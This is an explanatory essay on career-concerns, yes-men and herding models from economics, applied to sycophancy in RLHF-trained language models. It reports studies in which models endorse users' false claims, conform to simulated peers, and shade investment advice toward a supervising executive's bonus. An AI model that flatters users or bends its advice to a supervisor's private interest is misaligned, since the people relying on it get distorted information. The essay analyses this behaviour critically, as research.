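# Rewarding AI Advisers for Being Right Against the Consensus

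## Why advisers come to agree with the people who judge them

Advisers such as analysts, consultants and civil servants usually report to someone who already has an opinion on the question and often decides their pay. Economists have modeled how this affects advice since around 1990. The problem now also arises in AI, where developers train systems partly on whether people approve of their answers.

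A manufacturer is considering building a new plant. The head of the division thinks it will cost about $4 million, but her analyst, after a month of work, estimates $10 million. She decides his bonus in December, and nobody will know the plant's real cost for three years, so he has a reason to give her a figure closer to hers.

The month of work has given the analyst a *private signal*, evidence that the adviser has and the evaluator lacks. The *prior* is what everyone believed before he did the work. The *consensus* is the majority answer among his peers or, if they give probabilities, the average. He is *evaluator-following* if he reports what he expects his boss to favour instead of his own best estimate. When an AI system does this towards its user or rater, it is usually called *sycophancy*.

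His best estimate need not be $10 million. The boss may know a good deal about building plants, so an honest analyst who has some idea of her view should give it some weight. Part of any movement towards her view is therefore good reasoning, and only the excess is evaluator-following.

An evaluator's opinion can affect an adviser's pay through reputation as well as through a bonus. *Career concerns* are the incentive to act so that others will think one able, because future pay depends on it. The standard account is the economist Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In the model, a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows his talent exactly, including the manager, and no contract links his wage to his output. Employers pay what they expect him to produce, judging by his record. He works anyway, because good output today raises their estimate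 of his talent and so his wage tomorrow. Employers know how hard a manager in his position will work and allow for it, so his effort doesn't fool them. But he can't slack either, because output below the expected level would look like a lack of talent. In the simplest version, where talent never changes, the pressure is greatest early in a career and fades as the record grows. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of the paper and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

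Career concerns seem useful to employers, who get effort without paying for it directly, but Holmström shows that they can also discourage managers from proposing risky projects. Much of a manager's talent lies in picking projects, so every project he proposes is also a test of him. Suppose that he has an even chance of being talented, and that projects succeed 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% under an untalented one. After a success, employers put the chance that he is talented at two thirds. After a failure, they put it at one quarter. Weighted by how often each happens, these average one half, which is where he started. If his future wage moves in proportion to this estimate, proposing a project gains him nothing on average and makes his future wage riskier. A risk-averse manager would rather claim that he found nothing worth proposing, and nobody can show that he is lying.

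Training gives an AI system the incentives that a bonus or the next job gives a human adviser. In *RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a model to give answers that human raters prefer. This can produce sycophancy, because a rater may prefer an answer because it agrees with her. In *verifiable-reward training* (RLVR), developers base the reward on a check against a known answer or event, such as whether a program passes its tests. When the question calls for a probability, they can use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0), where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she says 50% or 90%.

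### A boss who can check a report only against her own view

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that have no objective measure of an adviser's work and rely on a supervisor's judgement. In his explanation, advisers conform even to a boss who isn't vain, as long as she wants her staff to make an effort.

A manager needs to know some number, such as the cost of a plant. A worker can estimate it, with an error that shrinks as he works harder, but he dislikes effort and she can't observe it. She would therefore like to pay him for accuracy. But she doesn't know the true number, so she can only compare his report with her own noisy estimate.

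The manager can still check the worker's findings against her own estimate. Both scatter around the same true number, so a worker who has investigated will tend to come closer to her estimate than one who has guessed, and she pays him more the closer he comes. This contract is sensible as long as he has no idea what she thinks. Once he has some idea, perhaps from hearing her in a meeting, he will use it, and he will give it more weight than he would if he were trying to get close to the truth.

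A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the prior is flat, meaning that every cost is equally likely before anyone investigates. The worker's signal and the boss's estimate each equal the true cost plus an error. The worker's reading of the boss equals her estimate plus a third error. The three errors are independent, and each has a variance (an average squared size) of 1. The worker's pay falls as the squared gap between his report and the boss's estimate grows.

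The adviser's own signal about the truth contains one error, so its variance is 1. His reading of the boss contains two, her error about the truth and his error in reading her, so its variance is 2. The best way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, here 1 and 1/2. His honest estimate of the truth therefore gives his signal a weight of 2/3 and his reading of the boss a weight of 1/3.

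If the analyst is predicting the boss's estimate instead, the reading is one error away from the target and his own signal is two errors away, so the weights switch to 1/3 on the signal and 2/3 on the reading. The weights depend only on the ratio of the variances, so they also apply to the plant. With a signal of $10 million and a reading of $4 million, the analyst's honest estimate is $8 million, but the report that best matches the boss is $6 million.

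The boss loses information when the worker conforms. An honest report has an average squared error of 2/3, while a conforming report has an average squared error of 1, which is no better than the worker's raw signal. If she knows how he weights her opinion, she can recover some of the information by subtracting that opinion from his report, but she can't subtract his error in reading her. Without him, her error variance is 1. Combining her estimate with an honest report lowers it to 5/9 (about 0.56), but a conforming report lowers it only to 5/6 (about 0.83), so conformity removes five eighths of the benefit of asking him.

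The contract also misdirects his effort, because it rewards studying the boss more than studying the plant. Under it, the expected squared gap between his report and her estimate is 2/3. If he studies the plant more and halves the variance of his own signal, the gap falls to 0.6. If he instead halves the variance of his reading of the boss, it falls to 0.4, a reduction four times as large. In the blog post *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the same waste, saying that the scheme may richly reward work that does nothing for a boss who wants a good estimate.

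The general formula is short. Write *v* for the variance of the worker's error about the truth, *w* for the boss's and *k* for his error in reading her. Then:

- the honest weight on the reading is *v* / (*v* + *w* + *k*);
- the weight that pays best is (*v* + *w*) / (*v* + *w* + *k*);
- the excess, which is the evaluator-following, is *w* / (*v* + *w* + *k*).

One way to shrink the excess is to make *k* large, which means that the boss hides her opinion. The model therefore implies that a boss should keep her view to herself until the last possible moment and stop her staff from comparing notes. Hanson thinks real offices differ from the model here, because most bosses of yes-men make their opinions plain. He conjectures that they do so because bosses have bosses. If a boss's own superior will judge her partly by whether her subordinates agree with her, she has a reason to tell them what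 to agree with. He offers no data for this, but it would explain why bosses reveal their opinions.

The other way is to make *w* small. When *w* is zero, the boss compares the report with the truth, and the excess disappears no matter how well the worker can tell what she thinks.

Prendergast's own remedy is more drastic. He shows that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether. A worker on a flat salary gains nothing by shading his report, so he may as well be honest, but he also gains nothing by working hard, so his signal gets worse. In the example, the boss learns more from the honest worker on a flat salary than from the motivated yes-man only if the variance of the honest worker's signal is below about 2.9, compared with 1 for the yes-man. This comparison leaves out what each contract costs her. Prendergast also expects conformity to push firms towards more centralised decisions,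 which makes sense if subordinates mostly report what their bosses already think.

Economists have disputed whether the trade-off between effort and honesty is real. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both. With the numbers above, this could work if the boss asks the worker for both his own finding and his reading of her opinion. She then computes the one-third, two-thirds forecast herself and pays him by how close it comes to her estimate. He can't gain by misstating either figure, and she sees his finding separately from his reading of her opinion. But she has to know the sizes of all the errors, he has to admit that he has read her opinion, and the contract still pays him to study it.

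### Being wrong in company

Even an analyst whose boss is entirely open-minded may have a reason to stay close to other people's views. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market can rationally ignore substantial private information and copy one another. Moving a report towards the common view to look well informed is called *reputational herding*.

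Their model has two managers, A and B, who face the same investment. Neither the managers nor their employers know whether either manager is able. An able manager receives an informative signal about whether the investment will pay off, and any other manager receives noise. Able managers see parts of the same truth, so their signals are correlated. They tend to be right together and, when something unforeseeable happens, wrong together. A decides first, and B sees A's decision before making his own. Everyone then learns how the investment turned out, and the employers revise their opinions of both managers.

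*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a symmetric version that is easy to calculate. The investment is as likely to be good as bad, and two able managers always receive the same signal. Suppose half of all managers are able, and an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time. If employers believe that B acts on his own signal, they revise their estimate of the chance that he is able from 50% to the following values.

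| B's decision | It proves right | It proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 65% | 46% |
| Opposite to A's | 53% | 13% |

B loses 4 points for a mistake that A also made and 37 points for one he made alone. In this version, two able managers never disagree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them isn't able, and if B turns out to be wrong, it is probably him. When both make the same mistake, both could still be able.

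Suppose A has declined and B's signal favours investing. The two signals cancel, leaving an even chance that the investment is good. If B follows his own signal, he can expect his reputation to end at 33%, the average of 53% and 13%. If he copies A, he can expect a little over 55%, so he copies. Employers can work this out too, so they learn nothing from B's decision and his reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. Any managers who come after B are in the same position. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) points out that every later manager then follows the first manager's signal, and that the later managers' own evidence is never revealed, however much of it there is. Everyone in this model learns the true result, so verified outcomes do not by themselves end herding.

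Scharfstein and Stein's result does not depend on correlation between able managers' signals, although they believed it did. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed this in a comment published under the same title. The original paper assumed that a manager learns nothing about his own ability from the signal he receives. In the symmetric version, this holds only if the prior is even. With an even prior and independent signals, B is indifferent between copying and contradicting A (45% either way), so the result appears to depend on correlation. With any other prior, B is not indifferent, even when the signals are independent.

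Suppose the prior chance that the investment succeeds is 60%, the signals are independent, and A invests while B's signal is bad. The two signals cancel, so the chance of success is still 60%. B can now expect a reputation of 48% if he invests and 42% if he declines, so he invests. He wants to have given the likelier answer, which after A's decision is "invest". He isn't trying to share the blame, because with independent signals an error hurts his reputation equally whether or not A makes it too. Investing may still be bad for his employer, because if a failed investment loses twice what a successful one earns, a 60% chance of success means losing money on average.

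Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding becomes certain with a long enough line of managers, whatever the initial prior. Correlated signals strengthen the tendency to herd, and herding sometimes requires them, chiefly when managers already know a good deal about their own ability. A manager who knows that he is good has a reason to disagree with the others. Some weaker managers then contradict their predecessor to pass for good ones, which also wastes information. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding", and it matters to anyone who wants to pay people for disagreeing.

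### The boss's opinion, the peers' choices and the common prior

"Conformity" can mean moving towards the boss's opinion, the opinions of one's peers, or the conventional view in the trade, and people often treat these as one. In the plant case, the boss may think $4 million, the other analysts $7 million, and the trade's rule of thumb may give $9 million. An adviser who wants to please will shade his report towards whichever of these he has in mind. If he defers to a boss with unusual views, he will disagree with his peers.

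In the problem Prendergast describes, advisers conform to the boss's *opinion*. This depends on the adviser knowing something of what she thinks, and it weakens if she keeps quiet. In a related problem, which AI systems readily show, the adviser serves the boss's interests rather than her beliefs. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models on investment advice and changed only two sentences of the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Those sentences specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The models' recommendations shifted towards the supervisor's personal interests, even under explicit instructions to be objective.

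People may conform to their *peers' choices* out of concern for reputation, as Scharfstein and Stein's managers do, but also for other reasons that a payment scheme would have to treat differently. Bikhchandani and Sharma list several. Pay may depend on performance relative to a benchmark, which makes straying from the benchmark risky in itself. Some people may just like to conform. Peers may also have useful information. Suppose investors decide in turn, each seeing what earlier ones did but not why. Once those who invested outnumber those who declined by two, the next investor's own signal can't outweigh what she infers from their choices. She invests whatever her signal, so later investors learn nothing from her decision. Economists call this an information cascade. When each signal is right 55% of the time, the cascade ends on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, barely better than the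 45% error rate of a person deciding alone. This can happen even when no investor cares about her reputation and each makes the best choice for herself given what she can see.

AI models can also move towards their peers' views. *Who Has The Final Say?* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between job candidates. The model rarely changed its first assessment on its own, but it clearly conformed when all eight simulated partners disagreed with it.

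The *common prior* can pull an adviser's report towards it even when his boss has no opinion and he has no peers. In the symmetric version with a single manager, he cares only about seeming able once the result is known. If the prior puts the chance of success at 70% and his signal is bad, he should now believe 56%. The investment is still more likely to succeed than fail, so he gives a favourable report because it is the one most likely to make him look able. His listeners stay at 70% when they should have moved to 56%. With these numbers he reports his signal faithfully only while the prior is between 35% and 65%. Advice of this kind therefore fails when opinion is already lopsided, and a boss would learn no more from him by hiding her view and keeping her analysts apart.

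Agreement alone does not show that advisers are conforming. Bikhchandani and Sharma use the term "spurious herding" for people who act alike because they face the same facts. For example, many investors sell shares when interest rates jump, without looking at what others are doing. Bikhchandani and Sharma also warn that telling this apart from real herding in actual data is very hard and may be impossible. The models show that honest, competent people can have a reason to conform, but not how much of the agreement in a given office comes from conforming.

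### The proposed cure

The obvious cure is an *outcome-based reward*, which the evaluator computes from the report and the verified result without using the judge's opinion. This sets *w* to zero in the formula above, so the adviser no longer gains by guessing what the boss thinks. A stronger version pays extra to an adviser who was right when most of his peers were wrong, to make up for the damage a lone mistake would have done to his reputation. The equivalent for an AI system is to train on checked answers and resolved events instead of raters' approval, or alongside it. The question to test is whether an adviser rewarded this way would report his best estimate. The extra payment might just encourage him to disagree, and he might still care more about how he looks than about his pay. The result may also come too late or not at all. The analyst's boss has to settle his bonus in December,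 but the plant takes three years, and if she believes him and doesn't build it, nobody will ever find out what it would have cost.

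## What carries over from human careers to trained AI systems

The analyst in the plant example leans towards his boss's figure because he wants his December bonus. A language model can come to do the same even if it wants nothing. In RLHF, raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second program that predicts how much raters would like a given answer. The developers then adjust the main model to make answers with high predicted scores more common. If answers that agree with the user tend to score well, training will make the model agree more often.

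Most parts of Prendergast's model have a counterpart in AI training. The rater's preference corresponds to the boss's noisy estimate. It partly tracks the truth, since raters often prefer correct answers, but it also reflects their mistakes and tastes. Cues in the prompt correspond to the worker's reading of his boss. In one test question, for example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says she thinks it can, which is wrong. The private signal is whatever the model has learned about muscle and fat. Prendergast's worker combines his two pieces of evidence to get as close as he can to the boss's estimate, and training pushes a model towards the combination that raters like best. Prendergast's drastic remedy, dropping incentive pay, would mean skipping RLHF, and the developer would lose everything else the model learns from the ratings.

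The comparison with human careers is weakest for the cues to the judge's opinion, because the user who writes a prompt isn't always the person who rates the answer. When the same person does both, the model can read the judge's opinion from the prompt, so *k*, the error in reading the boss, is close to zero. The user's opinion is a much poorer guide when a stranger rates the answer. For this reason, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that models become more sycophantic when people rate the answers to their own prompts, but they haven't tested this. Using separate raters might not remove the problem, because a rater may prefer the more supportive answer to someone else's question even when she doesn't share that person's belief.

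### When training for approval increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. They consider only prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that its answer endorses the false claim. An honest model that gives some weight to the user's opinion would also score above zero, so the change in score during training is more informative than the score itself.

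Developers usually want high rewards without moving the model too far from where it started, so they subtract a penalty for distance from the original model. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how much weight the developer gives to reward relative to the penalty.

Suppose the original model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for an endorsement and 0 for a correction. With *β* = 1, endorsements get a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 and corrections a weight of 0.7 × 1, so the trained model endorses the mistake 54% of the time. With *β* = 2, it does so 76% of the time. Instead of training the model, developers can sample several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*N*. With four samples, the chance that at least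 one endorses the mistake, and is therefore kept, is also 76%.

In general, write *p* for the original probability of agreeing. Write *M*₁ for the average of exp(*βr*) over the agreeing answers, *M*₀ for the same average over the correcting ones, and *Z* for the average over all answers. Then:

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *Z*

Agreement rises exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. When the developer pushes only gently, the condition is that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The change also depends on the factor *p*(1 − *p*). A model that initially endorses the mistake only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% with the same rewards and *β* = 1. Firm knowledge therefore protects a model, as long as the user's opinion didn't sway it much before training.

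The standard method learns rewards from raters' choices, setting the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If the reward model can match the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections when the log-odds in their favour, averaged over all pairings of the two, are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower because a near-certain loss has large negative log-odds.

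Very gentle training would make this model agree slightly less, but stronger training would make it agree more, because it nearly eliminates the absurd answers and leaves the plausible ones that raters prefer to a correction. With *β* = 1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 57% of the time afterward. A developer who checks only the average rewards, or only the early effects of training, could wrongly conclude that training reduces agreement.

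Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Under best-of-*N*, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on these prompts and fell on the others.

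So the same training can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others, and the overall effect depends on the mix of questions. In this test, the reward favoured honesty more often. The researchers compared only one pair of models before and after RLHF, and the trained one endorsed more of the users' mistakes. The 30–40% figure is rough, because the two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and a reward model may give higher scores to an encouraging tone regardless of content. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers often use much bigger ones.

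### Sycophancy when honesty earns more approval

In the account above, agreement spreads only where the reward favours it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that it can persist even where honesty earns more approval, if the model has the wrong theory of what its judges like. Economists call this misspecification, which means that the truth isn't among the possibilities the learner can consider.

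Their learner either agrees with the user or corrects her, and she either approves or doesn't. In the learner's model, agreeing wins approval with probability *θ* and correcting wins it with probability 1 − *θ*, so the model can't represent users who usually approve of both.

Suppose users actually approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreeing answers. A learner that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates that corrections would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects instead, it gets 80% approval, estimates that agreeing would get 20%, and keeps correcting. Both habits are stable, and the learner's starting point determines which one it ends up with. If it begins by agreeing more than 75% of the time, it ends up always agreeing.

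If users approve of fewer than half the corrections and fewer than half the agreeing answers, the learner keeps switching between the two, because each disapproval of one makes the other look better. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when users approve of more than half the corrections and fewer than half the agreeing answers. A learner without the mistaken theory would settle on honesty as long as it earned more approval than agreement.

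Xu and colleagues tested this on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model spent 50 rounds answering users who had made factual errors, and could see the feedback on its last ten answers. The researchers tested 100 combinations of the two approval rates, ten times each. The models were reliably honest at the combinations where the theory predicts honesty. Behaviour varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

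This is evidence about how models react to feedback within a conversation, since nobody retrained them. Training need not have the learner's blind spot, because a method that samples both kinds of answer to the same prompt can compare their rewards directly and would detect that corrections receive higher ones. A far simpler habit could also explain much of the pattern. A model that repeats an answer after approval and switches after disapproval would also have long runs when both approval rates are high and switch constantly when both are low. The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe has better support as an account of RLHF, because they tested it with reward models fitted to human choices. The trap still matters because a developer who rewards honesty slightly more may wrongly think that this is enough.

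### Telling a model whom it reports to

RLHF could leave a model with a general tendency to serve whoever seems to be in charge, not just a tendency to agree with the user's stated beliefs. *Loyalty Capture* tested for this by changing the supervisor named in the prompt. Its evidence is more mixed than its headline finding suggests.

The eight models advised a fictional company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast was $9.84 million, so the bonus was safe. In the other half it was $9.77 million, and cutting a research programme or a marketing campaign would save enough to reach the target. The models had to say how much of the research or marketing budget to spend, and no one asked them to help the chief executive. As a check, some trials asked about equipment whose cost would not affect operating income.

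The table shows how much more of the research or marketing budget the models recommended cutting when the bonus was at risk.

| Model reports to | Extra cut when the bonus is at risk |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| Board | 3.5 points |
| External auditor | 4.3 points |

Some of this may be reasonable, because a company about to miss a target might want to save money whoever gets a bonus. The effect of loyalty is the difference between the rows, which is 3.8 points between the chief executive and the auditor (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 8.6). The reported *p*-value of 0.065 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.129, so chance could easily account for a gap this size. Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor together gives slightly stronger evidence, with a gap of 4.2 points and a two-sided *p* of 0.055. For the equipment, the bonus made no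 detectable difference under any supervisor.

A follow-up with four of the models gives better evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the chief executive stood to gain and 4.2 points when the other executive did, and it was larger for the chief executive in all four models. When the researchers replaced the bonus with the company's own earnings target, the extra cut was 13.6 points. That version differed in other ways too, but it suggests that an ordinary corporate target can influence the advice as much as the chief executive's bonus can.

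The individual recommendations are also suggestive. Funding the research programme at $45,000 instead of $75,000 would free exactly the $30,000 needed to reach the target. Models reporting to the chief executive chose this figure in 30 of 320 trials when the bonus was at risk and in none when it was safe. Models reporting to the auditor chose it 13 times when the bonus was at risk and never when it was safe. The models evidently worked out the cut needed to reach the target, and did so more often when the person with the bonus was their boss.

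Five of the eight models made significantly larger cuts under the chief executive when his bonus was at risk, but OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't. Several of the eight were small or ageing when the trials began in April 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. When the prompt identified the bonus as a conflict of interest that must not affect the advice, the extra cut fell from 9.7 points to 1.9 in the four models tested. A general request to disclose conflicts had a smaller and very uncertain effect.

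### Where a model differs from an employee

If the loyalty effect is real, it may be harder to correct in a model than in an employee. An analyst usually has one boss at a time and one career, so his colleagues can learn which way he leans and allow for it. A developer's customers can give the same model a new supervisor by writing two sentences, and the direction of its bias may change with the supervisor. A correction that works when the model reports to a chief executive could be wrong when it reports to an auditor.

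A training reward also doesn't adapt as a labour market does, and in this respect the pressure to please is stronger on a model than on a person. Holmström's employers allow for the effort they expect, and employers in the herding models learn to ignore a copied decision. But a fitted reward model gives an answer the same score however common flattery has become, so a trick that earns a high score keeps earning it. The developer can collect fresh ratings and fit a new model, but somebody first has to notice the problem.

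The case for giving extra reward for correct disagreement is weaker for trained models in another respect. In the herding example, a lone mistake hurt manager B far more than a shared one, because employers compared him with A. A reward that scores each answer separately penalizes both mistakes equally. Part of the case for the extra reward was that it would make up for the damage to a dissenter's reputation, but a model trained this way suffers no such damage. The extra reward would need some other justification, such as the value to the listener of hearing something new.

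Unlike a human adviser's peers, an AI adviser's peers may be copies of the same model, which have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If nine independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but the majority of nine copies that always agree is still right only 70% of the time. Sampling makes real copies vary a little, so their majority's accuracy would fall between those figures, but a unanimous vote among them is much weaker evidence than it looks. Their agreement isn't conformity either, since copies can agree without seeing one another's answers. Rewarding an adviser for beating the consensus would mean little if the consensus came from nine copies of one model.

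A model also has no later career in which to benefit from a good record, and its developer may replace it before anyone knows whether its advice was right.

### The developer's reputation with its users

An AI developer has a career in something like Holmström's sense, because its revenue next year depends on what users think of its product today. Users can tell at once whether an answer was pleasant but may never find out whether it was correct. Developers who train on users' reactions pass the pressure to please on to the model. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributed the sycophancy of a 2025 version of GPT-4o to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

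The strength of this pressure depends on whether users want to be flattered. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this and how flattery affects people's choices. They gave each of 1,510 American participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide savings, how much to give a stranger and what a company would earn. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for a few minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot had a prompt meant to resemble ordinary consumer products, and the other had an extra instruction to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

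Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of the other models, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more flattery. These results count against the fear that competition will make chatbots ever more obsequious. No version was less flattering than the ordinary one, so the study doesn't show whether users would prefer less flattery than they get now. The companies may already have settled on roughly the amount users enjoy.

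The ordinary chatbot did favor the participant's initial leaning. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when the argument did so. Yet on average, the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. It shrank significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in one. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected conversations of this kind to push people further the way they already leaned.

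The likely reason is that the other 38% of the considerations were things people hadn't thought of. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The accuracy gain is better evidence of good advice than the narrowing, because two people with different tastes may both be right to choose differently. But with the more flattering version, the chatbot's bias toward arguments on the participant's side doubled to 59 points, and people's choices were not measurably less polarised than without a chatbot.

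Similarly, the boss in the previous section's example was better off with a yes-man than with nobody, but an honest report would have helped her more. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two degrees of flattery with no advice and did not include a franker chatbot. Since more flattery took away the benefit, less might have increased it, but we can't tell from their experiment by how much. Their participants had also only just seen each problem for the first time and talked about it for three minutes. Someone who returns every day to the same chatbot with a belief she has held for years may react differently.

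## Pay for accuracy versus a reputation for accuracy

Suppose the boss in the plant example waits the three years and then cuts the analyst's bonus in proportion to the squared gap between the analyst's figure and the real cost. The analyst's expected loss comes from his remaining uncertainty about the cost, which he can't change once he has finished his research, and from the squared distance between his report and his best estimate, which he can bring to zero by reporting that estimate. In the earlier example, he now reports $8 million instead of the $6 million that best matched the boss's opinion.

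Outcome pay also gives him more reason to study the plant than to study the boss, which reverses the old incentive. Halving the variance of his own signal lowers his expected squared error from 2/3 to 0.4, while halving the variance of his reading of the boss lowers it only to 0.6.

The boss doesn't need a perfect measure of the outcome. Her own estimate of the cost was noisy too, but it failed as a way to judge the analyst because he could partly predict it. If accountants later misstate the cost by an amount he can't foresee, his bonus becomes riskier, but his best report stays the same.

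So an outcome rule solves the yes-men problem for an analyst who cares only about his bonus. But an analyst may also hope for a better job elsewhere, and other employers needn't use his boss's formula.

### How a forecaster can look more accurate by being less accurate

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that accuracy is not the surest way to get a reputation for accuracy, even when everyone eventually sees the outcome. In the paper's model, forecasters predict a number such as next year's economic growth. Before anyone does research, everyone believes that growth follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a known mean. The *precision* of this prior, the inverse of its variance, is *n*. A forecaster's private signal equals true growth plus a normal error with precision *t*. Talented forecasters tend to receive signals closer to the truth,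 but neither the forecaster nor the market knows how talented he is.

His honest forecast is his best estimate, which weights the signal and the prior by their precisions:

honest forecast = [*t* / (*t* + *n*)] × signal + [*n* / (*t* + *n*)] × prior mean

Take *t* = *n* = 1, a prior mean of 2% and a signal of 4%. The honest forecast is 3.0%.

The market later sees the true growth rate and judges the forecaster's talent by how close his signal came to it. It has to infer the signal, because the forecast also draws on the prior, which is public. If the market believes he is honest, it infers from a forecast of 3% that his signal was 4%.

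But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so he expects the market to find that his signal was one point too high. He would look best if the market thought his signal had been 3%, the same as the growth he expects. He therefore forecasts 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with a signal of 3% would.

The same reasoning gives the general result. The honest weight on the signal is *H* = *t* / (*t* + *n*), so an honest forecast moves a fraction *H* of the way from the prior mean to the signal. The forecaster wants the market to infer that his signal was equal to his honest forecast. An honest forecaster with that signal would move only *H* of the way towards it, so the shaded forecast puts a weight of *H*² on the real signal. Here *H* is 1/2, so he moves a quarter of the two percentage points between 2% and 4%.

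Suppose growth does turn out to be 3%. The honest forecaster was exactly right, but the market infers that his signal was 4% and marks him down for an error of one point. A colleague who said 2.5% was off by half a point, but the market concludes that his information was perfect because it infers a signal of 3%.

The difference between the two weights, *H*(1 − *H*), is largest when the signal and the prior are equally precise. The forecaster would shade 3.8% down to 3.62% if the signal were nine times as precise as the prior, and 2.2% down to 2.02% if the prior were nine times as precise as the signal. He gains nothing from shading if his signal is perfect, because he then ignores the prior, or if there is no prior information.

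### Why the market ends up with less information

The market would eventually notice that forecasters shade. Suppose it learns to expect a weight of 1/4 on the signal, so it reads 2.5% as a signal of 4%. The forecaster still wants it to infer a signal of 3%, so he now says 2.25%. When the market adjusts to this, he says 2.125%. Each round halves the weight, and in the limit every forecaster says 2% whatever his signal.

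In an *equilibrium*, the forecaster's habits are his best choice given what the market expects, and the market's expectations are correct. The market cannot recover his exact signal in any equilibrium, because he would then always prefer to imitate someone whose signal was closer to the prior. Some forecasters with different signals must therefore give the same answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that one equilibrium has two answers: "high" for any signal above 2% and "low" for any signal below it. With *t* = *n* = 1, the market takes "high" to mean expected growth of 2.56% and "low" to mean 1.44%. A forecaster with a signal of 4% and another with a signal of 2.1% both say "high", although their honest forecasts would be 3% and 2.05%. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that the forecaster can credibly communicate the direction of his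 signal but not its intensity.

These answers aren't biased on average, since the market knows how to interpret them, but they carry less information. An honest forecast would reduce the variance of the market's beliefs about growth by 50%, while the two-answer version reduces it by 32%. In another equilibrium, the forecaster's answer has nothing to do with his signal and everyone rightly ignores him. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that, according to *The Economist*, a group of London dustmen once did surprisingly well at forecasting the economy. The dustmen presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect, but a single case is very weak evidence for the model.

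Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove in *Reputational cheap talk* that the problem doesn't depend on bell curves. Full honesty is impossible for almost any prior when signals vary continuously and contain information about ability. The single manager in the earlier example reported faithfully while the prior was between 35% and 65% because he had only a good or a bad signal, so his only possible lie was a large one. A forecaster who can choose any number can always shade it slightly. One exception is when the signal is either exactly right or pure noise, because no number other than the signal then has any real chance of being exactly right.

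### Fixing the rule in advance

Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that forecasters are honest again if the market commits in advance to judging them only by the gap between forecast and outcome. The forecaster then faces the same problem as the analyst with the deferred bonus, and his best forecast is 3.0%. A less sophisticated market can also get better forecasts. If it naively mistook forecasts for raw signals, it would again compare the forecast itself with the outcome, and his best forecast would again be 3.0%.

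Commitment is difficult because employers have a reason to break the promise once growth is known. To hire the most talented forecaster, they should use all the evidence, including what the prior contributed to each forecast. A firm can write a formula into a bonus contract, but it can't stop its competitors from judging its staff for themselves.

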